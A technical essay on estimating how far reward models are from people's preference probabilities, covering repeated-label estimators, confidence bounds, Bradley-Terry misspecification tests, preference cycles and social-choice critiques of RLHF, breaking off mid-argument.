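Measuring the distances among reward models is easy. If A predicts 0.5 on a comparison and B predicts 0.6, the divergence from A to B is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204 nats

The developer can average this over as many comparisons as needed without collecting any labels. Researchers have made maps of this kind for large language models. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) places 1,018 models according to the log-likelihoods they assign to a fixed set of texts, so that squared distances approximate divergences. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) extends this to responses given a prompt, and approximates the divergence between two models by half the variance of the difference in their log-likelihoods. These maps show how far the models are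 from one another, but not how far they are from the process that produced the text.

A developer can make the geometry exact for reward models by using the squared gap and the Brier score. Suppose A and B have Brier scores of 0.21 and 0.23, and the average squared difference between their predictions is 0.04. The point on the line through A and B that is closest to people's choice probabilities is a blend of 75% A and 25% B. Its Brier score is 0.2075, which is 0.0025 lower than A's, so A's squared gap is at least 0.0025, apart from sampling error.

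The remaining 0.2075 is the sum of h² and the noise in people's choices. It could all be noise, which would happen if about 71% of people agreed on every comparison, and the blend would then be perfect. If people were unanimous, there would be no noise, and the blend would typically be off by about 46 percentage points. So the map is a way to construct a better rival, and any better rival gives only a lower bound on the distance.

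To go further, the developer has to estimate the noise. Neither of Ponciano and Taper's entropy estimators can do this with one label per comparison. The crab estimator relies on hundreds of pairs on each tide. With a single label, every observed share is 0 or 1, so the estimated label entropy is always zero.

The nearest-neighbour estimator requires continuous measurements, and a label has only two values. A developer could apply it to the comparisons instead, by representing each one as a list of numerical features and using the identity

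label entropy = entropy of the labels ignoring the text + average entropy of the features within each label group − entropy of the features overall

The last two terms can be very large. For 4,096 independent features that follow a standard normal distribution, the entropy is about 5,812 nats. An error of 0.01% in that figure is 0.58 nats, and the label entropy is at most 0.693 nats. Berrett and colleagues' condition would also require the density to have more than 2,048 derivatives. Barber's theorems rule out useful bounds without an assumption of this kind, but nobody could check one for text.

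Reducing the text to a few features would make the entropy easier to estimate, but people's choices are at least as hard to predict from a few features as from the whole text, so this entropy would be at least as high as the one the developer needs. Subtracting it from the log loss would make the reward model look closer to people's choices than it is. If the features recorded only the length of each response, for example, every choice that length couldn't explain would count as noise, including cases where everyone preferred the response with the correct answer.

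## Estimating the distance from repeated labels

Asking a second person about each comparison is enough to distinguish the divided world, where every comparison splits people evenly, from the unanimous one. If a developer asked two randomly chosen people about each of 100 comparisons, they would disagree on about 50 in the divided world and none in the unanimous world, even though no learner can predict the labels in either. Johnson and colleagues use such pairs of labels to give guarantees that hold for any generating process.

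### Multiplying two errors

Write Y₁ and Y₂ for the two labels on a comparison, each equal to 1 if that person picked the first response and 0 otherwise. The estimate comes from multiplying the model's errors on the two labels:

(Y₁ − q)(Y₂ − q)

If the two people choose independently, the average of this product is the product of the two average errors. Each error averages p − q, so the product averages (p − q)². For p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, the possible results are:

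| Picks | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick the first response | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| One picks each | 0.42 | −0.24 |
| Both pick the second response | 0.09 | 0.36 |

The average is 0.0784 − 0.1008 + 0.0324, or 0.01, which is the squared gap. A single product gives almost no information about its own comparison and, unlike a squared gap, can be negative. But the average over many comparisons estimates the squared gap without any model of p(x), which can vary in any way from one comparison to the next.

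With one label, a developer has only the Brier score, which averages 0.22 in this example, including 0.21 of noise in people's choices. The second label measures that noise, because the average product is also equal to

Brier score − ½ × (rate at which the two people disagree)

Here two people disagree 42% of the time, so the estimate is 0.22 − 0.21.

Dividing each product by q(1 − q) gives an upper bound on the divergence. Since ln t is never more than t − 1,

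divergence ≤ p²/q + (1 − p)²/(1 − q) − 1 = (p − q)²/(q(1 − q))

For p = 0.7 and q = 0.6 the bound is 0.0417 nats, and the true divergence is 0.0216. The bound is about twice the divergence whenever the model's error is small.

### How many comparisons a certificate needs

The product of the two errors always lies between −0.25 and 1. With n independent comparisons, a one-sided 95% bound from Hoeffding's inequality therefore adds

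1.25 × √(ln 20 / (2n))

to the estimated squared gap. A perfect model has an estimate of about zero, so this margin is roughly the best result that anyone could certify.

| Comparisons with two labels | Margin on the squared gap | Square root of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0153 | 12 percentage points |
| 100,000 | 0.0048 | 7 percentage points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0015 | 4 percentage points |

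The last column is a root mean square error, so some comparisons could be much further off. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and its square root in proportion to 1/n^(1/4), so halving the figure in percentage points takes 16 times as many comparisons. To certify a squared gap of at most 0.01 for a perfect model, a developer would typically need about 23,400 comparisons, or 46,800 labels.

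Hoeffding's inequality gives wide bounds because it allows for the most variable data that the range permits. For a perfect model, the standard deviation of the product is only p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. With 10,000 comparisons, an ordinary large-sample interval would add at most 0.0041, or about 6 percentage points after taking the square root, but its 95% coverage is approximate. Johnson and colleagues also tried a method based on a hypothetical gambler who bets against each candidate value of the average. The method rules out the values on which the gambler would have won too much. It keeps the guarantee that Hoeffding's inequality provides, and its bounds were considerably tighter in their experiments.

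It can also help to ask more people about fewer comparisons. Four labels on a comparison make six pairs, and a developer can average the product over all six. Suppose that 70% of people agree on every comparison, the model is nearly perfect, and the developer can afford 20,000 labels. Two labels on each of 10,000 comparisons give a standard error of 0.0021, while four labels on each of 5,000 give 0.0012. The advantage shrinks or reverses if the model is very good on some comparisons and very bad on others, because the number of comparisons then matters more.

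Certifying the divergence directly is harder because the product divided by q(1 − q) has a wide range. It is −1 whenever the two people disagree, but can reach 19 if the predictions range from 0.05 to 0.95. Hoeffding's inequality then adds 0.245 nats with 10,000 comparisons and 0.024 with a million.

### What the rate of disagreement says about label entropy

A developer who knows only a model's log loss and how often two people disagree can still estimate the divergence fairly well. Suppose the log loss is 0.57 nats and two people disagree on 27% of comparisons. The chance of disagreement on one comparison is 2p(1 − p), so the average of 4p(1 − p) is 0.54. This quantity bounds the label entropy on both sides:

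4p(1 − p) ≤ entropy in bits ≤ (4p(1 − p))^(1/ln 4)

Both bounds also hold for averages over comparisons, because the left side is an average and the right side is a concave function of 4p(1 − p). The average entropy is therefore between 0.54 and 0.64 bits, or about 0.37 to 0.44 nats (one bit is 0.693 nats). This puts the model 0.13 to 0.20 nats from people's choices, before sampling error. With one label per comparison, the same log loss would have been consistent with any distance from 0 to 0.57 nats.

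The remaining range exists because we don't know how disagreement is spread across comparisons. The entropy is lowest if people split evenly on 54% of comparisons and all agree on the rest. It is close to its upper bound if people split about 84% to 16% on every comparison. We could distinguish these cases with four labels per comparison, because the labels would split two to two in 20% of comparisons in the first case and 11% in the second.

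Sampling error widens the range, but the range is still useful. Suppose the developer measured both figures on 10,000 comparisons and the predictions stay between 0.05 and 0.95. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each figure at the 97.5% level shows with 95% confidence that the divergence is at most 0.255 nats, compared with 0.606 nats from log loss alone.

### Why human agreement isn't a ceiling

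A reward model can match people's labels more often than two people agree with each other, so an agreement rate of 73% does not limit a model's accuracy to 73%. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first response in every comparison. Two randomly chosen people agree 58% of the time (0.49 + 0.09), but a model that always picks the first response matches 70% of the labels. The model does better because it always picks the more popular response, while a randomly chosen person prefers the less popular one 30% of the time.

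When people disagree on 27% of comparisons, the highest possible accuracy is between 73% and 84%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across comparisons. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) mentions that labellers agreed about 63% of the time on a preference dataset from Anthropic. If both labellers came from the same population, a perfect model could be up to 75% accurate on this dataset.

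A model can also beat human agreement without being close to p(x). Suppose that in every comparison, 84% of people prefer one response. Two randomly chosen people then agree about 73% of the time. A model that gives the preferred response a probability of 0.6 always ranks it first, so it agrees with a person 84% of the time, but its probability is still off by 24 percentage points.

### Letting a model see one of the answers

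An average distance doesn't show a developer which comparisons the model gets wrong. Johnson and colleagues train a model to estimate where it is wrong by predicting one person's answer, then predicting a second person's answer with the first in view. The first answer can't improve the second prediction if the model already predicts p(x) correctly, but it is informative if the model doesn't. The researchers compare the model to a student who copies from a neighbour only when the student doesn't know the answer.

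For a reward model, let q′ be the predicted probability that a person picks the first response, given that another person has picked it. The estimated squared error is

q × (q′ − q)

Suppose a model can't distinguish comparisons where p is 0.9 from equally common ones where p is 0.1, so it predicts 0.5 for all of them. If one person picks the first response, p is probably 0.9, and the best prediction for the second person, q′, rises to 0.82. The estimate is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5), or 0.16, which equals the squared gap, (0.9 − 0.5)². In the divided world, q′ would stay at 0.5 and the estimate would be zero.

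Johnson and colleagues prove that this works whenever the predictions for pairs of labels are calibrated. Among the comparisons that a model treats alike, the estimate then equals the average squared gap. Ordinary training on pairs encourages calibration but doesn't guarantee it, so they also prove a result (their Theorem 4.6) that doesn't assume it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take any model's predictions q(x) and any estimate V(x) of their squared error. Replace very small values of V(x) with a minimum, ε.
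2. On fresh comparisons with two labels each, calculate (Y₁ − q)(Y₂ − q) and divide it by V(x).
3. Find an upper confidence limit, γ, for the average of these ratios.
4. For a new comparison, use the interval q(x) ± √(γV(x)/β).

If the limit in step 3 has 95% confidence, then with probability at least 0.95 the procedure produces intervals that contain p(x) for at least a share 1 − β of new comparisons. An overconfident V(x) makes the ratios in step 2 larger, which raises γ and widens every interval. If V(x) is accurate and ε is small, γ approaches 1 with enough data.

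The simplest version uses the same V for every comparison. For a perfect model with 10,000 comparisons, Hoeffding's inequality then gives 90% intervals that extend about 39 percentage points either side of q(x), and a million comparisons reduce this to 12. A good V(x) makes the intervals narrower where the model is accurate. Their width also depends on ε. On an artificial curve with up to a billion pairs of labels, a very small ε inflated γ and made the intervals far too wide, while a large ε made them equally wide everywhere.

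The guarantee holds only on average over comparisons, as with Barber's intervals. The intervals needn't shrink to zero as data accumulates, because a model that can't distinguish two kinds of comparison is wrong about both. Johnson and colleagues conjecture that k labels per comparison reveal only the first k moments of p(x), so one label would give the average, two would add the variance, and so on.

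### The test on ambiguous images

Johnson and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, which contains 10,000 small photographs, to test training on pairs. More than 50 people sorted each photograph into one of ten categories. The model had to predict the share of people who chose each category, so it could be accurate even on images that people found ambiguous. Half of the images were for training and validation, and the other half were for testing. With so many labels per image, the researchers could calculate each method's squared error almost directly and compare it with the method's estimate. In a harder version, they added categories and scrambled the middle of each image.

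| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Network with a Gaussian process layer | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Ordinary network, trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Gaussian process layer, trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

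The errors are sums over the categories. In the harder version, the ensemble's error nearly tripled, while its estimate stayed at 0.014. The estimates from training on pairs rose along with the errors. These estimates were also more accurate for groups of images with similar estimates. For the Gaussian process network, training on pairs cut the average discrepancy on the original images from 0.048 to 0.009.

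Training on pairs didn't bring the predictions closer to people's answers. In the original task, the Gaussian process network had an accuracy of 94.9% and a divergence of 0.15 nats with either kind of training. With only 5,000 images for training and validation, some of the pair models overfitted and produced negative variances, which the researchers discouraged with a penalty. They are optimistic about using the method with large language models, but their tests with text used small models and artificial statements about the digits of π, and none involved preference labels.

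### When the two labels aren't independent

If the two labels depend on each other, the average product is (p − q)² plus their covariance. Suppose p is 0.7 and the second labeller copies the first one's answer a tenth of the time. The covariance is then 0.021, so a perfect model appears to be off by 14 percentage points. This error makes a certificate too cautious. A negative covariance is more dangerous because it makes the model look closer to human preferences than it is.

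Two people can choose separately and still be a biased sample. In the earlier example, half of all labellers always choose the shorter response and half always choose the longer one, so a model that predicts 0.5 is perfect for this population. But if a company always assigns both labels to people from the same group, they never disagree, and the model appears to be off by 50 percentage points. If the company always picks one person from each group, they always disagree, and the estimated squared gap is −0.25.

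Johnson and colleagues treat the input x as whatever information makes the two responses independent and identically distributed. In one of their experiments, a model learned to imitate pairs of experts crossing a frozen lake. Both experts knew where the ice was unsafe, but the model could see the unsafe patch only half the time. Because the experts shared this knowledge, the method correctly counted the model's ignorance of it as error. Similarly, if two software engineers both know that a program won't run, a reward model's ignorance of this would add to its estimated distance. Shared mistakes are treated the same way. If a fluent false answer misleads 90% of labellers, a model that predicts 0.9 has a squared gap of zero, so the method estimates the distance to people's choices, whatever the reasons for them.

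The comparisons also have to be new to the model. Suppose people split evenly on every comparison, and a model has memorised both labels and predicts the fraction that favour the first response (0, 0.5 or 1). The product is zero when the labels agree and −0.25 when they don't, so it averages −0.125, while the true squared gap averages 0.125.

### Preference datasets with repeated labels

Most preference datasets don't allow any of these calculations because they have only one label per comparison or give only the combined result of several labels. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) found four usable public datasets, and Nvidia's HelpSteer3 also has repeated labels.

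| Dataset | Labels per comparison | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 | Two crowdworkers and two experts |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 | Trained annotators, who rated each response |
| HelpSteer3 | 3, selected from 3 to 5 | Annotators from several fields and countries |
| PersonalLLM | 10 | Ten reward models |
| Reddit TL;DR, repeated part | 7.6 on average | People comparing summaries |

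PersonalLLM contains no human choices, so its repeated labels can be used only to measure how far a model is from the average of ten other reward models. HelpSteer3's labels come from people, but Wang and colleagues kept the three that agreed most, which removes much of the disagreement the calculation relies on. In a simplified case with five labellers and two options, at least three labels always agree, so the three kept are identical. If 70% of people prefer the first response, a perfect model then appears to be off by 39 percentage points.

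MultiPref is the most promising of these datasets. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it has 10,461 comparisons on 5,323 prompts, and 227 people labeled them. The experts among them have a graduate degree in a relevant subject. After very long texts are removed, about 26% of the labels are ties. A developer can count a tie as half a pick for each response, and the product then estimates the squared gap between q(x) and the average vote. The entropy bounds don't allow for ties because they require binary labels.

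Three studies report different rates of disagreement for MultiPref because they count different things. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that labellers disagreed in about 39% of comparisons, leaving out those where everyone gave a tie or only a slight preference. Wang, He and colleagues counted every comparison where at least two of the four labellers took opposite sides, and got 45.64%. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reports that the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, on a scale that includes ties. None of these percentages can replace the 27% in the earlier example. If there were no ties and four people took opposite sides in 45.64% of comparisons, two people would disagree in only 24% to 26%.

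Jha also compared the experts with the crowdworkers. In the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Chance could produce this rate even if the groups had the same preferences. If all four labellers came from one population in which two people disagree 27% of the time, and there were no ties, the groups would choose opposite winners in about 7% to 11% of such comparisons. A better test would subtract the average rate of disagreement within the groups from the rate between them. The difference estimates the squared gap between the two groups' choice probabilities.

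MultiPref's design also affects how a developer should combine the labels. Suppose 60% of crowdworkers and 80% of experts prefer the first response, and a model predicts 0.7. That prediction is exactly right for a population that is half crowdworkers and half experts, but pairing a crowdworker's label with an expert's gives an average product of (0.6 − 0.7)(0.8 − 0.7) = −0.01 instead of 0. Averaging the products separately for same-group pairs and mixed pairs, then giving the two averages equal weight, removes this bias.

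The small number of labellers is a separate problem. The 227 people gave about 184 labels each on average, but Hoeffding's inequality treats the comparisons as independent, so it understates the uncertainty if a few labellers have unusual tastes. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), which tests how well other people's ratings can replace an evaluator's own, accounts for this by resampling whole evaluators and whole prompts instead of single labels.

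Recent work has mostly used repeated labels to train reward models. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared Bradley-Terry models trained on the share of votes for each response with models trained only on the majority verdict. Training on shares produced smaller score differences, as it should when people disagree. For models trained on MultiPref, training on shares improved the Brier score on one benchmark from 0.295 to 0.236 but worsened it on another from 0.194 to 0.209. Fang and colleagues discarded every comparison with an even split, which would bias an estimate of distance made from the same data. For example, if people are evenly divided on every comparison and each comparison has four labels, a model that predicts 0.5 is perfect but appears to be off by 22 percentage points on the comparisons that remain.

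Halpern and colleagues come closest to estimating the squared gap. They train a group of reward models, each of which votes for one response, and compare the group's vote with the share of people who chose that response. On held-out prompts, groups of two to four models had a smaller error than any single model could achieve by voting for one response. That is a weak baseline, since an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict a share such as 0.7 by itself.

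The error that Halpern and colleagues measure also includes noise, because each comparison has few labels. They prove that this noise adds a constant to the squared gap, equal to p(1 − p)/n for a comparison with n labels. With four labels and p = 0.7, the constant is 0.0525, so a perfect model would appear to be off by about 23 percentage points. The constant is the same for every model, like the term that AIC leaves out, so it doesn't affect the ranking, which is all they need.

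With repeated labels, though, a developer can estimate this constant and subtract it. If a share s of a comparison's n labels favor the first response, the correction for that comparison is s(1 − s)/(n − 1). Subtracting it gives the same result as averaging the product over all pairs of labels. The test set would still be small. Halpern and colleagues held out 532 of MultiPref's prompts, or roughly 940 comparisons. With that many, a developer using Hoeffding's inequality could typically certify even a perfect model only to within about 22 percentage points.

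## From matching the labels to matching human preferences

With enough repeated labels, a developer can estimate how far a reward model is from people's choices. The estimate doesn't show whether more training data would reduce the distance, and a model could match people's choices exactly without matching their preferences. It helps to separate three distances:

- Estimation loss: the distance from the fitted model to the best model in its class. It shrinks as the developer collects more labels.
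- Class gap: the distance from the best model in the class to the choice probabilities. More labels of the same kind don't reduce it.
- Preference gap: the distance from the choice probabilities to what people prefer. It has no agreed unit, and single choices between two responses can't measure it.

The divergence is the sum of the estimation loss and the class gap. It doesn't include the preference gap.

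### A cycle that no scores can fit

Suppose a prompt has three responses. When people compare two of them, 60% choose A over B, 60% choose B over C, and 60% choose C over A. To predict all three percentages, a Bradley-Terry model would have to score A 0.405 higher than B, B 0.405 higher than C, and C 0.405 higher than A. This is impossible, because A would have to score 1.216 higher than itself.

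The best compromise is to give all three the same score. At the best fit, the number of wins that the model predicts for each response equals the number it actually gets. A gets 60% of the choices against B and 40% against C, which is an even record overall, and B and C have even records too. The model therefore predicts 0.5 for every pair, and its divergence is

0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.020 nats

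More data doesn't shrink the class gap, which is 0.020 with either 300 or 30,000 comparisons. It shrinks only the estimation loss, which is about 1/n nats for n comparisons because the model has two free score differences. That loss is 0.0033 with 300 comparisons and 0.00003 with 30,000.

A developer cannot detect this by ranking Bradley-Terry models. No network the developer tries can have an expected log loss below 0.693 nats on these comparisons, which is also the loss a perfect model would have if people split evenly. Takeuchi's penalty allows for misspecification, but it does not reveal this either, because for comparisons drawn at random it equals 2, the same as Akaike's count of parameters.

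Adding a candidate from outside the class would reveal the problem. One such candidate, a table with a separate probability for each pair, has an expected log loss of 0.673, and its AIC on 10,000 comparisons would typically be about 400 units lower. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) uses a similar comparison as a diagnostic. If a Bradley-Terry model predicts held-out choices worse than each pair's raw win rate does, the model may be misspecified. The paper also finds that discarding part of the data reduces these warnings, but a good fit then applies only to the remaining data.

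A cycle can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent. The cycle above arises if 40% of people rank the responses A, B, C, and 20% each rank them B, C, A, then C, A, B, and C, B, A. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic version, with three equal groups and majorities of two thirds, for which the class gap is 0.057 nats. It also cites a result that with only three labellers, the probability of a cycle somewhere approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. This can't hold for labellers who always agree, so it must depend on how much their rankings vary. One person's preferences can also be cyclic, which according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) happens when different attributes dominate different comparisons.

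The Bradley-Terry rule can also fail without a cycle, even if every individual follows it. Suppose half of all people score A two points above B and B two points above C, and the other half are indifferent among all three. Then 69% choose A over B and 69% choose B over C. Scores that reproduce those two figures predict that 83% will choose A over C, but only 74% do. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a similar general result, that pooled RLHF differs from the average of individual choice probabilities by a term that depends on how widely preferences vary.

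### Testing the whole class

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, developed a test of whether any Bradley-Terry model (also called Bradley-Terry-Luce) could have produced a set of comparisons. They measure misfit by the separation distance, the distance from the true choice probabilities to the nearest Bradley-Terry model. It is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the true and model probabilities over all ordered pairs of items. In the cycle, all six differences are 0.1, so the separation distance is √0.06, or 0.245. Dividing by the number of items gives 0.082.

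A small separation distance is hard to distinguish from chance. Makur and Singh define the critical threshold as the smallest distance, divided by the number of items, that a test can detect with worst-case probabilities of a false alarm and a miss that add up to at most one half. If people compare every pair of n items k times, this threshold is proportional to 1/√(nk). It is therefore half as large with 20 items and 20 comparisons per pair as with 10 items and 10 comparisons per pair.

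The test needs at least two comparisons of the same pair, because its statistic multiplies the errors on two labels for that pair. Nobody can test pairs that people never compared, since any choice probability is consistent with no data.

The theory doesn't supply the constant in the threshold, so Makur and Singh set the cut-off by simulation. They generated many datasets from random Bradley-Terry models, calculated the statistic for each, and used the value that only 5% exceeded. They also tried a cut-off based on loops. Under a Bradley-Terry model, multiplying the choice probabilities around a loop gives the same result in both directions. In the cycle, it gives 0.6³ = 0.216 one way and 0.4³ = 0.064 the other. They repeatedly reversed loops of wins in the data, which produced shuffled datasets that resemble Bradley-Terry data. The two cut-offs agreed closely.

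*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) extends the test to a larger family of models. In these models, each item has a fixed score, each comparison adds random noise to the scores, and the item with the higher total wins. Normally distributed noise gives a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, and Gumbel-distributed noise gives the Bradley-Terry model. When people compare every pair, the critical threshold is again proportional to 1/√(nk). The cycle fits no model in this family because fixed scores always rank the items.

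The two papers applied their tests to sports results and to a public chatbot leaderboard:

| Data | Items | Result for the Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| One-day international cricket, 1999–2017 | 8 teams | Rejected for most periods |
| American football (NFL), 2001–2016 | 15 teams | Fits short periods, rejected for long ones |
| Basketball (NBA), up to 2022 | 12 teams | Fits short periods, rejected for long ones |
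| LMSYS chatbot leaderboard | 5 to 21 chatbots | Fits small groups, often rejected for 21 |

In cricket, part of the misfit comes from home advantage, which a single score per team can't represent. In the other two sports, teams probably became stronger or weaker over the years. For the chatbots, Makur and Singh repeatedly split the data at random, fitted scores to one half and tested them on the other. The statistic exceeded the cut-off in about 10% of splits for small groups of chatbots and about 60% for a group of 21. Makur and Singh suggest ranking chatbots in groups of about nine.

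The increase from 10% to 60% doesn't necessarily mean that the model fits larger groups worse. The test becomes more sensitive as the number of items grows, so it could be detecting the same misfit more often. Makur and Singh also recorded which chatbot's response came first. If people tend to favour the first response they read, this would count against the model, as home advantage does.

Most preference datasets don't allow such a test. If each prompt has only two responses, a Bradley-Terry model with a free score for each response can match any choice probability between 0 and 1, so the data can't reject the model. A developer would need at least three responses to the same prompt, comparisons that form a loop, and at least two labels on each comparison.

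Failing to reject a model also isn't evidence that the model is right. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) tests for a property that every Bradley-Terry model has. Weak stochastic transitivity means that if at least half of people choose A over B and at least half choose B over C, then at least half choose A over C. The test assumes that this property fails and concludes that it holds only if the data strongly contradict that assumption. In simulations that included the 0.6 cycle, the test never wrongly concluded in 2,000 runs that the property held.

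This kind of evidence takes many labels. Suppose 60% of people choose A over B, B over C, and A over C. The test statistic is then about 0.040 times the number of labels per pair, and it has to exceed 4.23 to be significant at the 5% level. That takes about 105 labels per pair, and more for a reliable result. With majorities of 55%, it takes about 420. MultiPref has four labels per pair. Even passing the test would show only that people's choices put the responses in a consistent order, which is a much weaker claim than the Bradley-Terry rule.

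*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested the choices of language models. In nearly all cases, it rejected the assumption that choices reflect one score per option plus noise. This matters to developers who use language models as judges, but it isn't evidence about human choices.

Many researchers who rank models skip even simpler checks. Mac Nally and colleagues searched six leading ecology journals for papers that used information criteria to compare models. In more than half of these papers, the researchers didn't evaluate how well the top-ranked model explained or predicted the data. Developers of reward models usually do report accuracy on held-out comparisons. In the cycle, though, the best Bradley-Terry model is 50% accurate, the same as a perfect model would be if people split evenly.

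### What a choice probability of 0.6 leaves open

Even if a reward model has no estimation loss and no class gap, its predictions are consistent with very different preferences. Suppose p is 0.6 for some comparison. Everyone might slightly prefer the first response and pick it six times out of ten, or 60% of people might always pick the first response and 40% always pick the second. A reward model that predicts 0.6 matches p exactly in both cases, with the same score difference of 0.405.

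Repeated labels from different people can't distinguish a mild shared preference from a split population, because two randomly chosen people disagree 48% of the time either way. Asking the same person twice could distinguish them, because people would contradict their own earlier answer 48% of the time if they shared a mild preference, and never if the population were split. The repeat would have to come late enough that people had forgotten their first answer.

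Rankings of three or more responses also contain information that pairwise comparisons don't. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that such rankings are necessary to identify the mix of preferences in a varied population. If half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, the population splits evenly on every pair. It would also split evenly if all six possible rankings were equally common, but then a third of people would rank B first, whereas nobody does in the first case.

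Choice probabilities don't show whether either response is good. Scores of 5.0 and 4.6 for two excellent answers give a probability of about 0.6 that the first is preferred, and so do scores of −5.0 and −5.4 for two terrible ones. The probabilities fix the scores for a prompt only up to a constant, so a response that scores 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than one that scores 1 on another. Makur and Singh make the scores unique by requiring them to add up to zero, but this is only a convention. The comparisons in which Nvidia's labellers found no valid response would help to fix the constant, but the team dropped them.

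The strength of people's preferences is also uncertain. Suppose 30% of people score the first response 5 points above the second, and 70% score it 1 point below. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they choose the first response 48.6% of the time, so a reward model that matches their choices ranks the second higher. But on average, people score the first response 0.8 points higher. That average is meaningful only if one person's points are comparable with another's, which we can't determine from their choices.

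Exact choice probabilities may not identify the best behaviour either, as Knox and colleagues proved for choices between short stretches of behaviour.

### One reward for many people

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood makes most sense if people share a true ranking and disagree only because they judge it imperfectly. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Micha (2025) objects that people can also disagree legitimately because they have different values or priorities. Combining their preferences is then a problem for social choice theory, the study of how groups should make decisions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly describes the loss function as a hidden voting mechanism.

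The voting rule in this case is the Borda count, which ranks each response by its average share of wins against the others. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the same ranking. The fit matches predicted wins to actual wins, so if people compare every pair equally often, a response with more wins needs a higher score.

The Borda count can rank one response above another that a majority prefers. If 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, the Borda count puts B above A, although 60% prefer A to B.

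| Comparison | Share who prefer the first | Best Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

B gets the highest score, although most people think A is the best response. The class gap is 0.11 nats, and no Bradley-Terry model could do better. The ranking also depends on which responses people compare. Without C, the model would correctly predict that 60% prefer A to B.

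Social choice theorists call A the Condorcet winner because a majority prefers it to each of the others. A rule is Condorcet consistent if it always ranks such a response first. It satisfies pairwise majority consistency if, whenever some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, it returns that ranking. The Bradley-Terry fit fails both requirements here.

Micha's main result is that reward models whose score is a weighted sum of given features can fail pairwise majority consistency and even Pareto optimality. Pareto optimality requires a model to rank one response above another whenever everyone does. All responses share the same weights, so weights that reduce the loss on other comparisons can reverse one on which everyone agrees. The result extends to many other loss functions. Micha proposes a different rule, based on how many rivals each response beats by majority vote, that meets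 both requirements.

B may be the better compromise in the example, because everyone ranks it first or second while 40% of people rank A last. Someone who accepts this argument would reject Condorcet consistency rather than the Borda count. Either way, the example shows that even with unlimited data, a reward model's top-ranked response needn't be the one most people prefer.

The Borda count also rewards strategic labelling. If the 60% who favour A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B would fall to last place and A would come first. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* cites recent work on labellers who manipulate their choices in this way. Paid labellers who don't know how a company will use their answers have little reason to do so, but organised groups of volunteers might.

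Xiao and colleagues respond to the critique by pointing out that each comparison usually has at most one label. Every recorded share is then 0 or 1, and they prove that RLHF satisfies Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency on such data. They offer this to explain why RLHF works well in practice.

But the majority in their theorem is a majority of recorded labels, which here is one person's label for each pair. Suppose a different random person labels each of the three pairs in the example. A wins both of its comparisons in 36% of such datasets, B wins both in 40%, and the labels form a cycle in the other 24%. The reward model would therefore put B first more often than A, although it would always follow the labels it was fitted to. A network that learns from many prompts presumably also pools labels from similar comparisons, so the shares would again lie between 0 and 1 and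 the Borda count would apply again.

Xiao and colleagues also propose training on the majority label instead of the individual labels when a dataset has several labels per comparison. This satisfies both requirements whatever people's preferences are, and with enough labellers it would put A first in the example. But the model then overstates agreement. In the example, it would predict that almost everyone prefers A to B, when 60% do. A developer who wants the ranking to follow the majority may therefore have to accept a reward model that is further from p(x).

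Other proposals don't rely on a single ranking. A language model can respond differently at different times, so Xiao and colleagues suggest judging the distribution of its responses. Standard RLHF meets their criteria for preserving the ratios between people's preferences where that is possible, but it fails their criterion for fairness between groups. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) cites a proof that a single reward can't align a model equitably with diverse groups. The proposed remedy is to learn several rewards and maximise the benefit to the group that gains least.

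*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) lists alternatives to the Bradley-Terry model that researchers proposed because single scores can't represent cycles. One of them, Nash learning from human feedback, predicts the choice for each pair directly and treats training as a game between two players, each trying to produce the response that people prefer. In the 0.6 cycle, the solution is to give A, B and C equally often. This can remove the class gap, but the method still starts from pooled choice probabilities. If people choose the first of two responses 60% of the time, the solution is always to give that response, whether everyone mildly prefers it or 40% of people always reject it.

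## When the missing distance matters for choosing and using a reward model

A developer who only has to choose among several reward models doesn't need to know how far any of them is from people's choices. The argument for this has three premises:

- The developer has to use one of the candidates.
- The label entropy is the same for every candidate, so a difference in log loss equals a difference in divergence.
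- A reward model with a smaller divergence is more useful.

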